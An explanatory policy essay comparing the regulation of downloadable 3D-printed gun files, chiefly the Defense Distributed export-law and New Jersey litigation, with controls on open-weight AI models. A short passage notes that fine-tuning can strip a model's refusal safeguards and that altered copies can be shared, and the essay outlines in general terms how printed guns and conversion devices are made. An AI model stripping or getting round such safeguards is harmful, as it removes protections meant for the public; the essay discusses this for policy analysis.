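# What regulating downloadable gun files teaches about controlling open-weight AI

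## How a file becomes a gun, and how weights become a usable model

A gun file is a digital design from which a 3D printer or a computer-controlled cutting machine can make a firearm or part of one. Such files became a public issue in May 2013, when Cody Wilson, founder of the American group Defense Distributed, posted the design for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator online. Since then governments have tried export law, bans on distribution, filters in printers, rules on gun parts and bans on possession. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and a computer needs to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet.

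Downloading a gun file or a model's weights does not by itself hurt anyone. Several more steps must follow before anyone is injured. Different people carry out these steps with different equipment, and lawmakers can regulate any of them.

### From design file to working gun

The chain starts with a designer or, more often, a group of designers. *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web* (Schaufelbühl, Szwed and colleagues, 2023) describes collectives whose members share unfinished designs for testing before a final release. They usually publish the design in several formats, with written instructions, pictures and sometimes video. Somebody then has to host the files. Between early 2021 and April 2023, the researchers logged 2,133 entries on seven websites, spread over 45 accounts and folders. Many were duplicates or restyled versions, leaving roughly 1,000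 distinct designs.

Printing a gun part follows the same process as printing a figurine, according to *Printing Violence* (2025), a report from the American gun-control group Everytown. A CAD file describes the object's shape. Software turns that shape into movement instructions for the machine, which a CAM file can store. A printer then builds the object in layers, while a cutting machine carves it from a block. Most people once could not afford a 3D printer. According to Lothe's article for the Middlebury Institute, the first commercial 3D printing system cost about $300,000 in the 1980s, and an entry-level home printer now costs $200 to $300.

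A 3D printer rarely produces a whole gun. Modern firearms are modular, and Giffords' *Promulgate a regulation to update the definition of “frame or receiver”* (2020), a memo from another gun-control group, points out that American federal law regulates only one of the modules, the frame of a handgun or the receiver of a rifle. The law treats this part as the firearm and requires it to carry a serial number when sold. A buyer can order the remaining parts, such as the barrel and slide, without a background check. A person who prints the frame at home therefore makes the only part that a shop could not sell without a check. Assembled with the other parts, it becomes a ghost gun, a privately made gun without a serial number, which police cannot trace to a buyer. The gun still needs ammunition and someone willing to fire it.

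A case from Santa Rosa, California, shows the chain in use but stopped partway. In February 2024, police arrested a 14-year-old at his high school after searching his home, where they found a 3D printer, ammunition and the frame of an unfinished pistol. He had the file but did not yet have a gun. Lothe inferred the boy's probable route from the police photograph and found almost no checks along it that might have stopped a minor. There was no age limit on buying a printer, and the file sites and many of the shops selling metal parts had no real age verification. New printer laws have appeared since.

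### The kinds of homemade gun

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, calls a gun a "privately made firearm" if someone other than a licensed manufacturer completed it and it has no manufacturer's serial number. Making one is often legal, though many states are stricter than the federal government. According to the agency's guidance page, *Privately Made Firearms*, people may use a 3D printer as long as the gun is "detectable" under federal law, and they don't need to add a serial number unless they make guns as a business.

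Fully printed guns, like the Liberator, are plastic except for small parts such as a nail used as a firing pin. They are the weakest kind, because plastic handles high pressure and repeated firing poorly. Hybrid guns are mostly printed but use some metal parts for strength. Everytown stresses that designers of hybrids choose parts with non-gun uses, which no country regulates as gun components. Hybrids therefore matter most where gun parts are hard to buy, as in much of Europe.

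The most common printed gun in the United States is a printed frame or receiver completed with factory-made parts. Schaufelbühl and colleagues logged 1,544 entries of this type, compared with about 320 hybrids and 270 fully printed designs. They report that reliability rises from fully printed guns to hybrids to printed frames with factory parts, but so do cost and the skill required. The most reliable printed guns in the country therefore depend on the ordinary trade in metal parts, which a legislature could regulate.

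Guns assembled from kits need no file. The buyer receives the parts, including a nearly finished frame, and completes the work at home. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule on kits, and Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted the name of one, "Buy Build Shoot" (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). Official counts of ghost guns combine kit guns with printed guns, so a change in the total may have nothing to do with files.

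Conversion devices are small parts, sometimes 3D-printed, that make a semi-automatic pistol or rifle fire continuously while the shooter holds the trigger. The device can't fire anything by itself, but under federal law it is a machine gun even before anyone installs it, and possessing one without the proper licence can bring up to ten years in prison. The printed part may be attached to an ordinary factory pistol. Researchers disagree a little on how to classify such parts. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, a study of media and police reports, puts printed parts that attach to conventional guns in a separate category.

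### From training to a working model

Training is the first step in producing a usable model, and the expensive one. A developer runs huge amounts of data through specialised chips to adjust the weights until the model performs well. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that place about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and about 15% in China.

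The developer then decides whether to publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that most "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, though they can still run it and change it. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and through Microsoft's cloud service. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run these models on classified machines with no internet connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate.

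A platform like Hugging Face usually hosts the weights. By 2025 it held more than two million public models, according to a count Gomes cites. A platform is convenient but not essential. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the protocol as built so that no single party controls it.

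Next the user needs hardware, either owned or rented from a cloud company. Compressed versions of small models run on consumer machines, but the largest models require substantial computing power and technical skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

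Whoever holds the weights can also modify them. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. People fine-tune models for minority languages, medicine, or a company's own paperwork. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, sometimes unintentionally. Not every user needs to know how to do this because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the altered copy for ordinary users to download.

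The last step is using the model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. That privacy is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models, but it is equally available to criminals.

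### Why nobody can take a release back

Downloading a file makes a complete copy that still works if the original is deleted, and anyone who has a copy can upload it again. In the summer of 2018, a judge in Seattle ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing its gun files, and activists immediately began distributing them from another website (Meyer, 2018, *Those Banned 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Now Available on Another Site*). Schaufelbühl and colleagues ran into the same problem while collecting data, when sources disappeared and the files reappeared elsewhere. Ten years after the Liberator pistol's release, they had logged it and its variants more than 70 times, in over ten accounts and folders.

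Weights behave the same way because they are also files. A developer can release a model's weights at any time but cannot recall them. Özcan and colleagues write that open models "come with no undo button". The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas a corrected set of weights helps only those who install it. Licence terms are also hard to enforce after release. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

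Even when a file can no longer be recalled, removing it from well-known sites can still affect who finds it, because it then takes more effort to locate and more trust to open. A rule that comes too late for one release may also still come in time for the next, since gun designs have improved a great deal since 2013 and newer AI models replace older ones.

### Control points

A control point is a step where somebody can enforce a rule before a file leads to harm. The chains from gun file to gun and from weights to usable model have control points in common, though some match only loosely.

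| Step | Gun file | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Designer | Developer, through the choice of training data and safety testing |
| Publishing | Person who posts or sends the file | Developer, through the decision to release and to whom |
| Hosting | Websites, file-sharing services, search engines | Model-sharing platforms |
| Machine | Makers of printers and cutting machines | Chip makers and cloud companies |
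| Further inputs | Sellers of frames, kits, metal parts and ammunition | People and firms that modify models and pass them on |
| Use | Person who makes, keeps or fires the gun | Person or firm that runs the model |

Governments have already tried most of the controls in the gun column. New Jersey forbids distributing printable gun files to anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence, according to a February 2026 opinion from the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. New York has turned to regulating the printers. The Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that blocking software has to inspect every print job, and many gun parts look like pipes or hooks.

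For models, the strongest control comes before release. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences, since a later user cannot restore an ability the model never acquired. However, the user can still give the model the missing information while it runs. A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese company whose staff helped write that framework, says it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first and published the full weights only after safety evaluations.

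Proposals for the later steps differ over where enforcement could work. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) would target the platforms and cloud companies, which American law can reach. Gomes doubts that controls on distribution can work and would enforce rules through the chips, which are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. Chips that can enforce such rules are mostly still proposals, and millions of ordinary chips are already in use.

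### Why people compare the two

People compare gun files with model weights because both are easy to copy and send across borders, and both give strangers an ability that the publisher cannot supervise. Rozenshtein (2024) adds a legal reason in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas programmers also use source code to explain ideas to each other. Courts have faced a similar question about gun files.

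People with opposing politics compare AI to guns. MacCarthy responds to the objection that only bad actors would ignore a ban on dangerous models by noting that governments ban guns despite the same objection. In MacCarthy's view, those bans have greatly benefited public safety. *OSD 384*, a gun-rights newsletter from Open Source Defense, argues that Americans should think about AI through the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms, because dangerous technology is safer in many hands. Both arguments concern guns, which are physical objects that police can seize. The record on gun files is a closer test for AI models, but neither source examines it.

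### Access and harm

Two questions apply to every rule in that record. Did it reduce access, meaning fewer people obtained the file, the part or the finished gun? And did it reduce harm, meaning fewer people were shot, threatened or killed than would have been without it?

Police and platforms can make one source of guns scarce without reducing the number of guns made, because determined buyers may switch to another source. Everytown reports that home printing of frames sped up as regulation made kits harder to get. If that is right, the printing offset part of the gain from the kit rules. Conversely, a file may stay freely available while the threat of prosecution, or the difficulty of finishing the gun, keeps most downloaders from making one.

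The available numbers mostly measure neither access nor harm well. One popular file site claims more than 15,000 downloads for a single pistol design, but that figure doesn't show how many people printed it. Police recoveries come closer to measuring harm, but in the *Privately Made Firearms* chapter of its January 2025 trafficking assessment, ATF attributes the steep rise in recovered ghost guns both to more guns and to officers getting better at recognising them. The gap between access and harm is wider for models. A download count includes hospitals and students as well as criminals, and a criminal's copy matters only to the extent that it provides uplift, an increase in the ability to do harm over what that person could already manage with other tools.

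## Export law and the Liberator pistol files, 2013 to 2021

The American government first tried to control gun files by using export law against their publisher. Its dispute with Defense Distributed led to eight years of argument, including lawsuits in Texas and Washington State. None of the courts involved gave a final ruling on whether the government may stop someone from publishing a gun file.

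### The release and the letter

Defense Distributed was a nonprofit that said it aimed to promote access to arms by publishing free designs. From late 2012 it posted files for a trigger guard, two receivers and a rifle magazine, and in May 2013 it added the Liberator. Forbes, CNN and the Wall Street Journal covered the pistol. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* in 2016. Judge Edith Jones wrote in her dissent that people had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times". She gave no dates for that total, so it is unclear how many of the downloads came before the files' removal.

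On 8 May 2013 the State Department office that licenses arms exports wrote to Defense Distributed. Officials believed most of the files on the group's website related to controlled weapons, and they warned that it might have released technical data without the required permission. They told the group to take the files down and apply for a ruling on whether export controls covered them, and it complied. Fines for breaking the rules can exceed $1 million, and a deliberate violation can bring up to twenty years in prison.

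By then other people had copies, which they shared on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay. The files were still available there when the Fifth Circuit ruled in September 2016.

The department took nearly two years to answer the applications, although its regulations set a deadline of 45 days. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reports that the department found six of the original files subject to export control, along with several new ones. Defense Distributed posted nothing new while it waited. The files it held back included instructions for milling the receiver of an AR-15 rifle on the Ghost Gunner, a desktop cutting machine that the group sold. The department restricted exports of the files, but not of the machine or its manual.

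### How a posting became an export

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the president control exports of "defense articles". The State Department lists these on the Munitions List and regulates them through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 2013 the list included ordinary firearms up to .50 calibre and technical data, meaning the information someone needs to design, make or repair a listed weapon.

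Anyone who exports technical data needs a licence. The regulations at the time defined exporting to include disclosing the data to a foreign person, even inside the United States. Since foreigners can open a public web page, the State Department reasoned that posting a gun file for unrestricted download counted as exporting it.

ITAR exempts information in the public domain, such as the contents of bookshops, libraries and open conferences. The department applied this exemption only to information that was already public. It maintained that anyone who wanted to make new technical data public, including on a free website, needed its approval first. In June 2015 it proposed adding this approval requirement to the regulations and stating expressly that putting technical data on the internet is an export. It had adopted neither change by the time the Fifth Circuit ruled.

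Jones thought the whole interpretation was wrong, because to export something ordinarily means to send goods abroad for trade, and Defense Distributed was giving information away at home. The department had administered arms export controls for nearly forty years without taking action against anyone for posting files online. In the 1990s, during the *Bernstein* litigation over encryption software, one of its officials had told a court that it did not review general scientific publications in advance. The department also accepted that the same gun data could circulate at American trade shows and in libraries, where a foreign visitor could read it.

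The majority replied that Defense Distributed could legally limit publication to United States citizens, but that it wanted unrestricted worldwide download. The department had suggested that the group could check its users' citizenship. Jones called this "ludicrous", because people can easily give false details online. People abroad can download files from a public website, so a rule against exporting a file also stops its publisher from offering it openly to Americans, who could legally have it.

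### The Texas lawsuit

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department in Texas. They mainly argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a government ban or licensing rule that applies before publication. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would let them publish while the case went on.

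The government's lawyers argued that the files were the "functional equivalent" of weapons. They said anyone with a commercial 3D printer could use them to produce a lethal gun "automatically" and could easily modify it to get past metal detectors. They warned of assassinations, attacks on aircraft, and spare parts for terrorist groups and countries under arms embargoes. Lisa Aguirre, a senior State Department official, added that publication would undermine the laws of countries with stricter gun controls and damage relations with them. Much of this argument appears in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2018), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in the later Seattle litigation.

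The Texas judge refused the injunction, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal two to one. A party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that this harm outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the order would not damage the public interest. The majority assumed that the publishers would suffer irreparable harm and decided the appeal only on the balance of harms and the public interest.

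The majority reasoned that wrongly refusing a temporary injunction would suspend Defense Distributed's right to publish only for a while, whereas wrongly granting one would let the group post as many files as it liked, and these "would remain online essentially forever". The majority thought the copies already on The Pirate Bay supported this point, since they showed how long a file survives, and the group had more files ready to release.

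This argument would support a temporary ban on releasing any file that cannot be recalled once it is published, including model weights, as long as the government could show a serious security interest. It also makes it easy for the government to delay. The Fifth Circuit described the publishers' loss as temporary, but they had already been unable to post their files for more than three years.

The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech, whether posting them was an export, or whether the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. It called these "difficult questions" and left them to the trial court.

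Jones, dissenting, would have decided the constitutional questions in the publisher's favour. Jones reasoned that the government was restricting speech because of its subject, since the State Department was not concerned with CAD files for jewellery or kitchen supplies. Such a restriction is lawful only if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and Jones found this one too broad because it reached any hobbyist who discussed gun construction on a web page that a foreigner might visit. Officials could also refuse a licence whenever they thought refusal "advisable", and courts could not review their refusals. Jones also cited the government's past advice. Justice Department lawyers had warned around 1980 that requiring approval before people could publish unclassified technical data would probably be unconstitutional, and in 1997 the department had argued against a general ban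 on publishing bomb-making information.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about what a gun file does. Jones, dissenting, wrote that a CAD file does not direct a machine to do anything. A person must supply other software, a printer, materials and the know-how to assemble the parts, so in Jones's view the file differs from a blueprint only in degree. Jones therefore set aside *Corley*, an earlier case about a program that unlocked copyrighted material by itself. The comparison with blueprints works well for a drawing of the Liberator, the pistol that started the case, but less well for the Ghost Gunner files, which the majority said let owners of the machine make metal receivers "in a largely automated fashion". The government's description fits those files better than it fits the Liberator files.

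The full Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal in March 2017 (*On Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, 2017). A dissenting judge wrote in *Defense Distributed v. United States* that the publisher had been "effectively muzzled for over three years". That November, the government urged the Supreme Court not to take the case (Justice Department, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, 2017).

### The settlement and the reaction in Seattle

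In April 2018 the government asked the Texas court to dismiss the lawsuit and repeated its warnings about national security. Later that month it agreed to a tentative settlement that gave Defense Distributed almost everything it wanted. The State Department would propose a rule taking the files off the Munitions List. Until the rule was final, the department would suspend the controls. It would also send the group a letter approving the files for unlimited distribution.

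The settlement did not explain why the earlier warnings no longer applied. Officials later cited a multi-year review, which had concluded that guns up to .50 calibre gave the United States no critical military or intelligence advantage. The review was part of an export control reform that President Obama had begun in 2010. But it dealt with small firearms in general, most of which were already sold in shops around the world. The earlier warnings had concerned plastic guns that metal detectors might miss and that people could make almost anywhere.

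The department's proposed rule, published in May 2018, did not mention printed guns. The government disclosed the settlement on 10 July, the day after the public comment period ended. On 27 July the department issued the letter and the temporary change, and Defense Distributed posted its files the same day. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle three days later. On 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik ordered the department to restore the controls, and the group took the files down again.

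Judge Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington replaced the emergency order with a preliminary injunction in August. He based it on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Congress requires 30 days' notice before the government removes an item from the Munitions List, and the department had given none, so Lasnik thought the states would probably win on that point. He also saw serious questions about whether the decision was arbitrary, because the department had considered only military advantage when Congress had told it to consider world peace, national security and foreign policy.

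For the purposes of the injunction, Lasnik presumed that Defense Distributed had a First Amendment right to publish the files, without deciding whether they were speech. He then found that the likely harm to the states far outweighed the burden on the group. In his words, the right was "abridged" but not "abrogated", since the group could still send the files by email or mail to people within the United States.

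Supporters of the publisher saw the settlement differently. In *Yes, Washington, First Amendment Even Protects Firearm Blueprints*, the libertarian Cato Institute describes it as the government finally giving up a fight against free speech, until "a partisan group of state attorneys general" intervened. Cato notes that the publisher's website held everything from ordinary blueprints to files for 3D printing. That variety makes it harder than either side suggested to give one answer on whether the files are protected speech.

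In November 2019, Lasnik ruled for the states in *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, and cancelled the letter and the temporary change. This was a final judgment on the merits, but it settled only whether the department had followed the rules for agency decisions. The government could try again with better procedure, and did so within three months.

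### The move to the Commerce Department

On 23 January 2020 the State Department removed non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms up to .50 calibre, and related technical data, from the Munitions List. The Commerce Department took over control of their export under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Fully automatic weapons stayed under ITAR, so the files for them did too.

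Gun files were a small part of this change. The State Department had issued an estimated 10,000 licences for the products involved, and one firm that joined the case was paying a $2,250 annual registration fee although it exported no firearms. But the EAR's published exemption leaves most information that is already public outside export control, so a person could have freed a gun file from control by posting it online. Commerce at first proposed no special treatment for gun files. After many members of the public objected, it added a paragraph to the final rule, 15 CFR 734.7(c), that keeps some gun files under control.

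Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day. In March another Seattle judge let the rest of the transfer go ahead but kept gun files under ITAR. The judge found in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) that the new paragraph "seemingly comes out of left field", so the public had had no chance to comment on it. The judge also thought the State Department had still not explained why its earlier warnings no longer mattered.

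In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, overturned that injunction by two votes to one. The majority held that courts had no power to hear the case because a 1989 law bars judicial review of the "designation" of defense articles. The states argued that this law protects only decisions to put items on the Munitions List. The majority answered that the 1976 act gives the president a power to "designate" items but no separate power to remove them, yet presidents had been removing items for decades. It reasoned that if designating includes removing in the 1976 act, it must also do so in the 1989 law. The dissenting judge replied that Congress must have regarded removal as a different kind of decision, because in 1981 it separately required advance notice of removals.

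The challenge to the Commerce rule failed because Congress has exempted the department's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act. The same exemption would make it hard for anyone to challenge a Commerce export rule on model weights under that act, whether they thought it too strict or too lax.

The Ninth Circuit did not rule that the transfer was wise or that the government had explained it properly. Its reading of the 1989 law also undercuts Lasnik's rulings, which had assumed that courts could review removals. In July 2020, the court had already dismissed an appeal against the 2019 judgment as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. Its decision on the transfer took effect on 26 May 2021, according to a Federal Register notice (2021), and control of the files passed to Commerce.

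### Which files 15 CFR 734.7(c) covers

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. Paragraph (c) makes an exception for certain gun files, which stay under control even after publication. A file falls within the exception only if it meets every test in the table.

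| Test | Stays controlled | Falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| What the file makes | A complete firearm, a frame or a receiver covered by the listed export categories | Other parts, such as a magazine or trigger guard |
| How it became public | Posting on the internet | A printed book, a library collection or an open conference |
| What form it takes | An electronic format "ready for insertion" into a printer, cutting machine or similar equipment | A paper blueprint, or a file that needs substantial further work |

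If a file meets all the tests, anyone who wants to post it publicly needs permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, requires authorisation to export the transferred items to any country or to release related software to foreign persons in the United States. The published exemption does not cover a file sent privately to a customer abroad, because a private message is not publication.

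The hardest test to apply is "ready for insertion". The regulation lists G-code and AMF as examples of suitable formats. G-code is ready for a machine to follow, but AMF, like a CAD file, normally needs conversion first. The phrase therefore seems to allow some routine conversion, but the regulation does not specify how much. If it allows a lot, many ordinary CAD files are covered, but if it allows very little, a publisher can avoid the rule by leaving the last step to the user.

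That last step may be easy. The states gave the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in Seattle, evidence that printing a gun takes "virtually no expertise", even when the file arrives in a format the printer cannot initially read. They called the new rule toothless. Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* repeats their argument that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" gun files. The federal government replied that the Commerce rule reproduced the protection ITAR had given. The court disagreed in 2020 and found that the new wording appeared narrower.

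The judge seems right about that. ITAR had covered technical data of almost any kind, including written instructions and files for minor parts. The Commerce rule focuses on files for the part that American law treats as the firearm, in the form closest to a finished product. That makes the rule easier to defend against Jones's complaint that ITAR threatened hobbyists and journalists, but it also leaves more of the useful material unregulated. The paragraph was still in force in August 2026. To enforce it, the Commerce Department has to identify who posted a file and have jurisdiction over that person, which is difficult when the poster is anonymous or abroad.

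### What the controls delayed

Export law kept Defense Distributed from posting the controlled files on its public website from May 2013 until at least the end of the 2018 litigation over the injunction, except for a few days that July. The delay mattered most for files that nobody outside the group had seen, such as the milling instructions for the Ghost Gunner. It mattered much less for the Liberator, because anyone willing to search a file-sharing site could download the pistol's files throughout that period.

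Judge Lasnik thought even this small obstacle was worth keeping. Nine of the disputed files were already online in 2018, but he doubted that a copy in a remote corner of the internet was as easy to find as one on the publisher's own site. That is plausible for a curious teenager, but less so for an armed group with a technical specialist, which was the kind of user the government had mainly warned about. Export control therefore probably did more to slow casual downloaders, many of them Americans it was never meant to restrict, than the foreign enemies cited to justify it.

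The order to one publisher did not hold back the technology either. Jones pointed out that designs for six-shot and eight-shot printable handguns were available online by November 2015. The roughly 1,000 designs that researchers counted on ordinary websites come from a period mostly after the Commerce rule took effect. The rule may not cover some of those designs because of their format or because they make only minor parts, but people looking for a printable gun still had many to choose from.

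The legal fight may also have publicized the files. News coverage, a government letter and a lawsuit by several states all drew attention to the designs, and the 2018 order prompted activists to copy them. Showing that publicity increased copying overall would require comparing downloads before and after each event, which is impossible with Jones's undated total. The Liberator was already famous as a novelty, so many people would probably have downloaded it without any government action. Judge Lasnik reasoned that further publication could not be harmless if the group fought so hard to publish and so many officials were alarmed. The group's persistence is weak evidence of harm, since people also fight hard over principles.

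It is even harder to judge whether the controls prevented any violence. The Fifth Circuit majority relied on the State Department's forecasts and cited no crime committed with a printed gun. The technology was young in 2016, and forecasts were perhaps all anyone could offer. Although they could justify caution about files that were not yet public, they could not show that keeping those files off one website made anyone safer.

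Export law was weak here largely because designing a gun takes few resources. When one publisher stopped, hobbyists elsewhere carried on with home computers and cheap 3D printers. A frontier AI model takes far more to produce, so an order that stopped one developer before release could keep a much larger share of models from becoming public.

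## New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files

The federal export controls left Americans free to send gun files to one another. In 2018 New Jersey tried to keep the files from people in the state, whoever sent them, and Defense Distributed has fought the ban in court ever since. The state won its biggest victory on 12 February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) held that computer code does not automatically count as speech under the First Amendment, but did not decide whether gun files do.

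### The letter and the statute

In July 2018, the month the federal settlement let Defense Distributed post its files, New Jersey's attorney general wrote to the company, threatening to sue unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files "for use by New Jersey residents" by 1 August. The state had not yet passed a law on gun files, so he relied on negligence and public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the public. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), he also urged the company's internet providers to drop it.

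The files were off the website by 31 July, the day a Seattle judge restored the federal controls, so their removal can't be attributed to the letter alone. From August, Defense Distributed used its website as a shop and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

New Jersey closed that route in November with a criminal statute, N.J. Stat. 2C:39-9(l). It forbids anyone who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer under state law to make a gun, receiver, magazine or component with a 3D printer. It also forbids distributing, to a person in New Jersey without that registration or licence, CAD files or other digital models that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make any of those items. Both offences are second-degree crimes, the second most serious of the state's four grades.

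The legislature defined "distribute" broadly, to include giving, lending, mailing, displaying, advertising or offering a file, whether or not for money, and agreeing to do any of these. Emailing a file privately is therefore distribution, as is posting it on a public website. The ban also applies to more kinds of file than the Commerce Department's later export rule, because it expressly names CAD files and covers files for magazines and small components.

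The statute allows sending files to registered or licensed manufacturers in New Jersey and does not restrict sending them to people elsewhere. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 with encrypted transfers. The company screens recipients, turning away people outside the United States and anyone living in or visiting New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence. This screening doesn't quite match the statute, because the federal government also licenses dealers, who may not be registered manufacturers under New Jersey law.

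### Three earlier rulings on code

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech. They relied on three appeals court decisions from around 2000. Lawyers often cite these decisions for the idea that code is speech, but the courts agreed on less than that phrase suggests.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a professor challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. He had written it in source code, which people can read but which software must translate into object code before a computer can run it. The Ninth Circuit majority found the source code expressive because cryptographers used it to state hypotheses precisely and to check one another's work. It gave no opinion on object code. A dissenting judge regarded encryption source code as a building tool. The ruling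 is not binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew it to rehear the case, though the rehearing never took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption code that he had written to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can exchange ideas in it, and it did not ask how people used his code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Under this approach, a court considers what a program does only when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate it. The Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny for that decision, which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

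The defendant in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In deciding whether code is speech, the Second Circuit looked at who was communicating with whom. It held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, and that a program supplied to an ordinary user may or may not be. It treated code that one programmer passes to another as speech, whether source code or object code. The defendant still lost because Congress had aimed the law at the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which is not speech.

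### The Third Circuit's test

The New Jersey case took more than seven years to reach this question. The plaintiffs first sued in Texas, and in 2021 a judge there transferred their claims against New Jersey to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit ruled the transfer unlawful and had the Texas court ask for the claims back, but the New Jersey court repeatedly refused. It dismissed all the claims in *Defense Distributed v. Platkin* (2023).

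On appeal, Krause distinguished First Amendment coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if the government must justify restricting it under free-speech law, and protects the activity only if that justification fails. Under *Junger*, source code is covered almost automatically. Krause rejected that approach and required whoever claims the right to show that the particular use of code restricted by the law communicates ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, is not covered.

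Krause thought the musical score was a poor comparison because writing and playing music are always expressive, whereas a programmer can write code for a home appliance without expressing anything to anyone. Code also doesn't become expressive just because it could teach somebody something. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. Krause thought aeronautical charts were a better comparison, because they are full of information but courts have treated them as products, much like a compass.

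To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, courts that follow the ruling look at five factors:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it and with whom, or with what machine
- its purpose, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both
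- what it communicates, if anything

Krause did not rank the factors or explain what happens when they conflict. They could easily conflict for a CAD file of a pistol frame. An engineer can open the file and learn from the design, while another person can convert it with software and print it without looking at it closely.

### Why the plaintiffs lost

Krause never applied the factors to a gun file. The plaintiffs lost because their complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, did not contain enough facts to make their claim plausible.

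The plaintiffs had not shown which of their files the statute restricted. They listed formats such as .stl, .igs and .stp without identifying which were CAD or CAM files. They also listed files "concerning" the Liberator, which might have contained anything from a printable design to a history of the pistol. Some files, such as texts about federal gun law, were plainly outside the ban.

The plaintiffs also had not explained what the restricted files expressed. They alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which Krause treated as an unsupported conclusion. The trial judge had already told them what was missing and offered them a chance to add detail, but they declined, so the dismissal became final.

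The Third Circuit therefore left open whether a CAD file for a gun is speech, whether New Jersey may still ban its distribution if it is, and whether the statute was a prior restraint. Krause noted that CAD and CAM files may not fit neatly into the division between source code and object code, and that different formats could raise different issues. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a group that had filed a brief supporting New Jersey, went further than the ruling in its headline, *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026).

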